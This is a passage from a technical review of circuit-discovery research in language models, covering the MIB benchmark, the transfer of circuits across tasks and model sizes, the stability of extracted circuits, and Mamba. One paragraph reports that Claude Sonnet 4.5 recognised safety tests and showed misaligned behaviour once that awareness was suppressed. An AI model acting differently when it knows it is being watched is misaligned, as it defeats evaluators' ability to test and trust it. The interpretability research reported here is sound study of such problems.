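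The 3.9% reuse of neurons across prompts is also hard to interpret. The model may use different neurons for different prompts, or the method may be choosing among interchangeable ones. Scores from a single prompt are also noisy. Averaging over prompts can help, as it did for Arora and colleagues' 200 subject-verb neurons, which also worked on new sentences. A neuron circuit can therefore describe a task well even if circuits found from single prompts share few neurons.

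### Using one task's circuit on another

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied the transfer test across tasks. Studies of people suggest that language and arithmetic rely on largely separate brain areas, so they looked for a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of ten tasks, with 500 prompt pairs per task, and kept 2.5% of the edges.

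To measure how well task *B*'s circuit performs task *A*, they keep *B*'s edges, replace all the others with activations from *A*'s counterfactual inputs, and compute

*F*(*A*, *B*) = average over pairs of [ (*m*(*B*'s circuit) − *m*(counterfactual)) / (*m*(base) − *m*(counterfactual)) ]

where *m* is usually the logit difference for task *A*. Only the list of edges comes from *B*. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with each row giving the source of the circuit and each column the task it has to perform:

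| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject-verb agreement | Naming a category ("roses, and other" → flower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
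| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are almost interchangeable, so they seem to depend on the calculation rather than the symbols. The arithmetic circuits recover almost none of the performance on subject-verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two domains are largely separate.

The separation is much weaker in the other direction. The agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums in digits, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. Scoring random connected circuits with the same number of edges would show how much of that 0.24 is specific to the agreement circuit.

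The paper's main charts divide each circuit's score on a task by the score of the task's own circuit, which can exaggerate transfer. In one task, the model must identify which part of an expression to calculate first. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for naming categories scores 0.26 on this task and the task's own circuit scores 0.24. The ratio of 108% looks like perfect transfer, but each circuit recovers only about a quarter of the behaviour. The paper also reports the undivided scores, which are safer to read but still sensitive to small denominators, because they average a separate ratio for each pair of prompts.

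Circuit size also affects how well a circuit transfers to other tasks. Spelling out a sum requires no calculation, yet its circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits when it keeps 2.5% of the edges. The spelling circuits transferred less well when the researchers kept only as many edges as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. The 2.5% circuits had probably included edges that spelling didn't need.

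### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Kisako and colleagues found fairly specific circuits using EAP-IG, whereas Li and Subramani applied the same method to whole components and found almost no specificity. The difference between keeping a circuit and removing it could explain much of this gap. Suppose two tasks, sums and agreement, both need an MLP block X, but sums also need head *a* and agreement also needs head *b*.

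| Intervention while the model does sums | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep X and *a*, remove the rest | Works |
| Keep X and *b*, remove the rest | Fails |
| Remove X and *a* | Fails |
| Remove X and *b* | Fails |

If two tasks both depend on X but each also needs components that the other doesn't, removing either task's circuit breaks both tasks and so doesn't show that they differ. Keeping only one task's circuit does show this, because X alone isn't enough for the other task.

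The replacement values add to the effect. Zeros and averages erase a component's prompt-specific contribution, while a counterfactual activation preserves whatever the original and counterfactual prompts have in common, so general processing mostly continues. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with averages, and the gap for whole components under EAP-IG rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. They did not report results using each prompt's own counterfactual activations, which would be easier to compare with the other studies.

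The evidence therefore fits circuits that combine widely shared components with narrower routes for each task. Both parts can help explain how a model does sums. A researcher who wants to disable one ability without harming others needs the removal test, and on current evidence should start with neurons rather than whole blocks.

### Choices that can create a shared circuit

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that claims that two models share a circuit can depend heavily on a detail that papers rarely mention. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One model was dense and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They extracted circuits from both and compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads.

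On proofs that both models solved, the Jaccard index between their top ten heads was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight heads. But the ranking used each head's number of connections, and many heads were tied. The program broke ties by list order, which was the same for both models, so heads early in the list tended to fill both top tens. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

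Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. Even a high index may not show that extraction is repeatable. Repeated extractions from the same model had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model.

Comparisons of circuit size were more stable. The researchers extracted three kinds of circuit, ranging from a compact set of components to a much wider graph, from models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. Within each kind, the ranking of the starting checkpoints by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. The components themselves may still have differed, since two circuits of the same size can have none in common.

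The sparse model also passed a test of specificity. Some proofs combine rules, and their circuits include components found in none of the single-rule circuits. Removing these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This separation is much cleaner than Li and Subramani found for most tasks in ordinary language models, but the model was sparse and trained only on these proofs, and the test used one training run.

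Sheng and Fu recommend that a study of extracted circuits should state:

- which kind of circuit it reports
- the extraction rule and pruning threshold
- how it scores components and breaks ties
- the random baseline
- whether an attention head's query and key count as one component or two
- whether it compares heads, groups of connections or something else
- which controls limit the claim.

The results on stability suggest that a claim about a task's mechanism should also come with the number of repeated searches and a table of every circuit's faithfulness on every prompt variant. The table takes little work once the circuits exist. Uniqueness is harder to check because repeated runs of one method may keep finding similar circuits. Sheng and Fu cite work by Chen and colleagues that penalises overlap between circuits during the search and finds several quite different circuits that are all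 faithful for the same task.

### Does finding a mechanism help to change it?

One practical reason to locate a behaviour is to edit it, for example to correct a fact without retraining the model. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where causal methods locate a fact poorly predicts which layer is best to edit.

This may be because patching identifies where the information behind the current answer passes through the network, whereas an edit can work anywhere from which a new answer can reach the output. If a model retrieves Paris's continent in layer 6, for example, changing the weights in layer 12 may still be enough to make it answer "Asia". The dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues described are another possible explanation.

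An edit should also leave everything except the target fact unchanged. Localization could still help with that, but the results on specificity are discouraging. Li and Subramani note that changing a weight matrix may affect every task that depends on it, and they cite evidence from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that edits often change more than intended. Li and Subramani's own experiments are indirect evidence, because setting a whole MLP block to zero is far more drastic than slightly changing its weights. They also note that the problem applies less to methods that adjust a direction in the activations.

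A direct test of whether a circuit helps with editing would compare the same edit at the location the circuit suggests, at random locations of the same type, and at the location that works best on a validation set. It would score each edit on the target fact, rewordings of it, and unrelated facts. If the circuit's location does no better than the one chosen on the validation set, the circuit has not helped with editing, though it may still be a good explanation.

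### Judging interpretability by practical results

Two leading laboratories have shifted from trying to explain whole networks towards work with more immediate uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would measure progress mainly through practical tasks. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who helped develop attribution patching and ACDC, were among those who wrote it.

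The team was disappointed with progress towards complete explanations, both its own and the field's. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant for understanding a model. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected probes built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team also listed self-repair among the obstacles, because causal interventions are harder to interpret when a network compensates for a missing part.

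Its main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did better than SAE features. This work didn't require a circuit, but it did require checking that the intervention had reduced awareness of the test and not simply disrupted the model.

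A year later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models completely, and now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He first cites current needs. Developers need ways to monitor activations directly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they need to investigate why models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems. Neither need is evidence that circuit research has failed.

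Google DeepMind likewise does not call for an end to ambitious reverse engineering, which it describes as one bet among several. Its more contentious claim is that such work should be judged, like everything else, by whether it helps on a task. A reader replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that almost nobody can predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. The objection gives some reason to fund basic research, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular circuit is right.

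The DeepMind team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a task under the practical standard. A circuit for IOI could meet the standard by letting researchers predict which rewordings will make the model choose the wrong name, provided they had not used those rewordings to find the circuit.

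## Comparing results across model families and sizes

MIB tests one model from each of four families, and each model is a different size. If a method scores better on Llama-3.1 than on GPT-2 Small, the cause could be the model's size, architecture, training data or accuracy on the task. Scores on many shared tasks would help separate these causes, but the circuit track has scores for all four models only on IOI.

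Accuracy doesn't consistently rise with model size. Mueller and colleagues report that when the models generate freely, Qwen-2.5 completes 99% of the IOI prompts correctly, GPT-2 Small 92%, Gemma-2 83% and Llama-3.1, the largest, only 71%. When the models only have to rank the right name above the wrong one, all four score 100%. Llama-3.1 therefore passes MIB's 75% threshold on IOI only when it is scored on ranking. On ARC Easy, Qwen-2.5 scores 73% by both measures, just below the threshold.

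Mueller and colleagues excluded Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 from the arithmetic circuit tests because these models split numbers into digits. Their accuracy was also too low for them to be included. Gemma-2 gets 65% of additions and 43% of subtractions right, and Qwen-2.5 gets 37% and 29%.

### MIB's results by model

These are the CMD scores on IOI, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
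|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The apparent effect of model size depends on the method. With IFR, IOI appears harder to localize as models grow. With mean ablation, it appears by far the easiest to localize in the largest model, and with EAP-IG the models hardly differ.

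Path scoring's CMD rises from 0.02 in GPT-2 Small to 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, but EAP-IG-activations finds circuits with a CMD of 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. Good circuits therefore exist in Qwen-2.5 and path scoring misses them, so its high CMD isn't good evidence that the model spreads the task over much of the network. Tokenization can't explain the rise, because every name is a single token in both models. Chance in the test sample can't explain it either, because IOI has 1,000 test prompts. The two models may still do the task differently, in a way that makes some methods fail and not others.

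On ARC Easy, where lower scores are better, EAP-IG-activations scores 0.04 in Gemma-2 and 0.30 in Llama-3.1, and the scores are the same on the private test set. EAP and EAP-IG-inputs also do worse on Llama-3.1, but their scores only rise from 0.04 to 0.11. So part of the gap seems to come from the model and part from EAP-IG-activations working poorly on it. Llama-3.1's size alone doesn't explain the poor score, because EAP-IG-activations scores 0.01 on IOI and 0.00 on arithmetic in the same model.

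Bootstrapped edge selection has the largest gap between models on MCQA, where Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.07 in Gemma-2 and 0.45 in Llama-3.1. The test set has only 50 questions, but ordinary EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.14 on Llama-3.1, so the selection step probably causes most of Llama-3.1's high CMD. The 110 training questions may have been too few to determine the sign of important edges in Llama-3.1, but Gemma-2 had the same 110, so sample size alone can't explain the gap.

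| Difference | Explanations the scores make unlikely | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Path scoring on IOI, GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 | Tokenization of names, a small test set, no good circuit in Qwen-2.5 | Different mechanisms, problems in the search |
| EAP-IG-activations on ARC Easy, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | A small test set, model size alone | Different mechanisms, different accuracy |
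| Bootstrapped selection on MCQA, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | No good circuit in Llama-3.1 | Different mechanisms, too few training questions |
| Carry variable, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 | A small test set | Tokenization, accuracy, size, different mechanisms |

The carry is the hardest of these to interpret. DAS averages 31% in Gemma-2, close to chance, and 54% in Llama-3.1, where it probably found the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry. Llama-3.1 keeps each number as a single token and gets 96% of additions right, while Gemma-2 splits numbers into several tokens and gets fewer right. It is therefore unclear whether tokenization or accuracy explains the gap.

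DAS's mean scores for the position of the right option and the three attributes of a city differ by at most two points between models. If Llama-3.1 were generally easier to analyse, it should lead on these variables too, so the small differences are some indirect evidence that its lead on the carry comes from something specific to arithmetic, such as tokenization or accuracy.

Even these matches need some caution, because MIB drops every example where the model gets the original input or a counterfactual input wrong. When random letters replace A to D in the MCQA options, Llama-3.1 is right 90% of the time, Gemma-2 70% and Qwen-2.5 only 52%. So at most 26 of the 50 public test questions can pass the filter for Qwen-2.5, compared with 45 for Llama-3.1.

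### Changing only the size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers compare models from the same family. They have to compare what the components do, because no head in a larger model has both the same name and the same function as head L9H9 of GPT-2 Small.

The Pythia models are convenient for such comparisons because their developers trained every size on the same data and published checkpoints from throughout training. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues used them to study indirect object identification (IOI) and, according to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found consistent circuits across sizes. Similar algorithms recurred at different sizes and stages of training, although the components implementing them varied.

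Bayat Makou and colleagues' results support the idea that a circuit's components can vary while the computation stays the same. They ran their main tests on a copying task and repeated them on subject-verb agreement in the same five Pythia models. In all five, circuits found with common words and circuits found with rare words had different edges but worked on one another's prompts. Since edges can differ this way within one model, a difference in edges between a small and a large model is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

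As early as 2023, Lieberum and colleagues recovered parts of the mechanism that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, uses to answer multiple-choice questions. Circuit analysis of a model this large is still an exception. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most circuit discovery has stayed at around 8 billion parameters or below.

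### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If models of different sizes use similar algorithms, a circuit found cheaply in a small model might help to locate the circuit in a large one. Shao and colleagues tested this on MIB's tasks by learning a mapping between the two models' components. For Llama-3 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, it works like this:

1. Score all 528 attention heads and MLP blocks of the 1B model for a task, using node attribution with integrated gradients.
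2. Multiply the 528 scores by a matrix *W* to get a score for each of the 3B model's 700 heads and blocks.
3. Convert each new score into a number *m* between 0 and 1, and set that component's activation to *m* × (base value) + (1 − *m*) × (counterfactual value).
4. Adjust *W* to bring the 3B model's predictions closer to its normal ones, with a penalty on the average *m* so that it doesn't keep everything.

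The training never uses a known circuit for the 3B model. In the strictest test, Shao and colleagues trained *W* on all but one task, then used it to predict a circuit for the remaining task.

They scored the predicted circuits by CPR, where a random mapping gets 0.25. The first row below comes from running the attribution method on the 3B model itself.

| Circuit for Llama-3 3B | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
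|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Transfer from 1B, task left out | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Same, with the 1B scores shuffled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Transfer beats direct attribution on average, mainly because direct attribution fails on IOI and arithmetic, scoring between 0.25 and 0.28. On the three multiple-choice tasks, where direct attribution has some success, transfer ties on one and scores lower on two. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner scores in smaller models, which would explain how a circuit transferred from a smaller model can beat one found directly in the larger model.

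Shuffling the small model's scores removes most of the benefit, so the mapping uses information about which components matter in that model. On ARC Easy, however, the shuffled scores still give 0.40. Li and Subramani's component circuits overlapped heavily, so some of the predicted circuit may consist of components that the 3B model needs for every task. A useful further control would be to train one fixed set of *m* values on the larger model, without any scores from the smaller one.

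The results for other pairs of models are weaker. These are average CPRs, with each tested task left out of training:

| Source and target | Components | Direct attribution | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 528 to 700 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 528 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 700 to 1,056 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 to 364 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
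| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 360 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 364 to 612 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap between the models grows. The Llama-3 averages don't show this clearly. The 1B model's circuits transfer about as well to the 8B model as to the 3B model, and they transfer to the 8B model better than the 3B model's circuits do. Transfer does worse than direct attribution on the 8B model because direct attribution works much better there than on the 3B model.

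The size gap doesn't explain the Qwen-2.5 results either, since the 0.5B and 1.5B models have almost the same number of components. A weak source model could be a factor on subtraction, where Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets only 29% of questions right. But the same model gets every MCQA question right, and transfer to the 1.5B model still scores exactly 0.25 on that task. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen-2.5 may organise its components differently or give noisier attribution scores.

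The paper also reports transfer as a percentage of the direct score, which makes the failures look milder. For MCQA from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, the best transfer score is 0.30 and the direct score is 1.07, so the reported recovery is 28%. A random mapping would score 0.25, or 23%. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores lowers the recovery to 6%. The same correction lowers the figure for Llama-3 1B to 8B from 50% to 34%.

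Transfer also did poorly in an extra test on the GPT-2 family. On IOI, direct attribution on GPT-2 Medium has a CPR of 1.42, but transfer from GPT-2 Small has a CPR of 0.25, no better than a random mapping.

Training *W* requires many runs of the larger model, with up to about 65,000 examples in the left-out tests, so the method saves compute only if researchers reuse the mapping for many tasks. A more flexible, non-linear mapping raised the average CPR from 0.38 to 0.50 when Shao and colleagues trained and tested on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on left-out tasks, which matter more because the mapping is meant for new tasks.

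### One behaviour in four model families

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The noun that should come next in their prompts depends on animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something inanimate, such as a storm. Many nouns would fit, so the score is the average logit of several hundred animate nouns minus that of several hundred inanimate ones.

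They controlled several of the differences that complicate comparisons between models in MIB. From 16,305 plausible prompt pairs, they kept the 9,532 in which the key words were single tokens in all four models. A model succeeded on a pair if it favored animate nouns for one prompt and inanimate nouns for the other. All four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the main experiments, each model's circuit came from 500 of the pairs on which that model succeeded, so the exact prompts still differed between models.

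They ranked connections with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The share of connections in this table follows from each model's number of layers and heads:

| Model | Heads per layer | Possible connections | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11,600 | 1,342 | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 238,000 | 16,806 | 7.1% |
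| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 46,000 | 4,992 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 32 | 690,000 | 12,017 | 1.7% |

(These counts treat each head as having one input, so GPT-2 Small has fewer connections here than the 32,491 edges in MIB.)

Qwen 3's circuit contains by far the smallest share of its model's possible connections, but more than twice as many connections as Gemma 3's. Qwen 3 has four times as many heads per layer as Gemma 3, which gives it 15 times as many possible connections at about the same number of parameters. Neither the share nor the count is a neutral measure, so the table doesn't show which model localizes animacy more. The circuit sizes are also approximate because the search tried only a limited set of sizes. Llama 3.2's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.92, and a somewhat smaller one might have reached 0.85.

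The circuits found by the search were far more faithful than random circuits with the same number of connections, which had a faithfulness within about 0.02 of zero in every model. The search was also fairly repeatable, as circuits found with three different random seeds overlapped by at least 80%.

Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections lowers faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, and the first MLP block is among the most important components in each. Information about the verb is available early, and later MLP blocks push the output towards animate or inanimate nouns. Punzo and colleagues call this a common pattern. However, the evidence for a shared animacy mechanism is weaker than it seems, because a model may need its first MLP block for almost any task.

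They then tried the circuits on sentences from BLiMP, an existing set of grammar tests, and on proper names instead of common nouns. Each cell gives the full model's accuracy, then the circuit's:

| Test | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, same nouns | 85% / 95% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 70% | 84% / 33% |
| Same sentences, proper names | 100% / 69% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 79% |
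| New sentences and proper names | 86% / 5% | 94% / 17% | 84% / 47% | 94% / 52% |

The GPT-2 Small circuit does best on the first test and worst on the third. A fixed bias could produce both results. The BLiMP sentences seem to require an animate noun every time, so a circuit that always favors animate words would score 100% and one that always favors inanimate words would score 0%. The second test avoids this problem because it includes both kinds of prompt. On that test, all four circuits keep much of the behavior but fall short of the full models, and the Llama 3.2 circuit transfers best.

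### State-space models

Mamba models are state-space models, which carry a compressed memory forward through the text and update it at every token instead of using attention. Most benchmarks for circuits and features assume a transformer, but researchers have started to apply the same methods to Mamba. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues reported similar mechanisms in transformers and Mamba, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted circuit analysis of the indirect object identification (IOI) task to Mamba.

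In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied how Mamba handles boundary tokens, such as the start-of-text token and line breaks. A gate controls how strongly each token overwrites the memory, and it opens unusually wide at these tokens. In the first version of Mamba, each channel of the memory has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate.

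The researchers selected the roughly 5% of heads in Mamba-2 2.7B whose gates respond to the start-of-text token but not to other boundaries. Removing these heads hurt the model's predictions of the first eight tokens of a text much more than removing random sets of the same size. A second set, made up of the most strongly activated heads, had at least as large an effect, and the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The first result therefore does not establish that the selected heads are the circuit.

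Jiang and Zhang conclude that the circuit the method finds is not the only one. But their result also fits a single larger mechanism that needs both sets, since removing either would break it. To show that the two sets are alternative circuits, researchers would also have to check that the behaviour survives when they keep each set without the other.

Suppressing the selected heads' output had a much larger effect than changing the signal used to select them, which is the part of the gate that responds to the input. Changing that signal raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 15%. Suppressing the output raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, and even 1.5 nats makes the right token about 4.5 times less likely. With the output suppressed, the model also failed all 30 trials of a simple retrieval test that it had passed every time before. Intervening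 on the gate alone would therefore have greatly understated the heads' importance.

In the first version of Mamba, the selected channels matched the causal effect more closely. Jiang and Zhang also ran their main tests on four Pythia transformers and didn't find comparable overlapping sets. They think that sharing a gate makes each Mamba-2 head handle several kinds of boundary, which spreads the computation over more heads. A control that grouped channels at random gave results consistent with this explanation, but the comparison with Pythia can't establish it because Mamba-2 differs from a transformer in many other ways.

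Size also changes which layers produce the effect. In the first version of Mamba, intervening on only the first layer produces 46% of the full effect in the 130-million-parameter model but 13% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Much of the mechanism has moved to later layers in the larger model, so measuring only the first layer would make it seem to nearly disappear.

### What a fair comparison requires

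To separate the effects of model family and size, a comparison would need at least two families, each tested at two or more sizes that roughly match across families. It would also need to control for several other differences.

1. **Use the same prompts after tokenization.** Run every model's tokenizer first and keep only the pairs whose key words line up in all of them. Punzo and colleagues lost about 40% of their plausible pairs this way. The loss isn't random, since long and rare words are more likely to go.
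2. **Match accuracy on individual pairs.** Two models can both be right half the time on different prompts. The strictest rule keeps only pairs that every model gets right. If the four models in the animacy study succeeded independently, about 5% of the pairs would remain, or 485. The real number is probably higher because models tend to find the same prompts easy, but the result then applies only to easy prompts.
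3. **Score circuits at several matched sizes.** MIB's smallest circuit has at most 0.1% of the edges, which means 32 edges in GPT-2 Small and about 1,600 in Llama-3.1. Reporting faithfulness against both the share and the number of edges shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.
4. **Score random circuits in every model.** As the Qwen-2.5 transfer scores show, percentages can mislead when the chance level isn't zero.
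5. **Repeat the search with several seeds and samples.** A difference between two models means little if two searches in the same model differ as much. Three seeds are enough to notice an unstable method but too few to estimate its spread well.
6. **Use more than one discovery method.** With path scoring alone, Qwen-2.5 looks very different from GPT-2 Small on IOI. With EAP-IG it doesn't.

The comparison should also use only base models or only instruction-tuned models, because otherwise a difference between families could be due to instruction tuning.

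### Cost, access and the largest models tested

With these controls, comparing four models using three seeds and two methods takes 24 searches per task, before adding any random circuits. Each search also takes much more compute in larger models, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

MIB has no scores for exact patching, learned masks or optimal ablations on any ordinary model larger than Qwen-2.5 0.5B because of limits on time and memory. Checks against a known circuit also take a lot of computation. MIB's model with a built-in IOI circuit has only six layers and hidden vectors with 64 entries, but training it took 70 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU.

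The models tested are small and fairly old by the standards of late 2026. MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The animacy study used newer models, but none with more than about 4 billion parameters. Kisako and colleagues found circuits in Qwen3-8B, and the largest model in the tests of features for variable roles was Gemma 3 12B. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is larger than any of these and was studied by its developer's own researchers.

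The developers of the strongest models of late 2026 don't release the weights, so only they can run these tests on those models. Anthropic intervened on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, but such work doesn't produce a score that others can compare with MIB scores.

Some models with public weights are still hard to test because they have around a trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes, or 25 GPUs with 80 GB each, before a researcher stores any activations or gradients. Many of these models also send each token through only a few of their MLP blocks, called experts. If the base and counterfactual inputs use different experts, a component active in one run has no matching activation in the other. MIB's rules don't cover this case, so a researcher would have to decide what to patch before comparing such a model with Llama-3.1.
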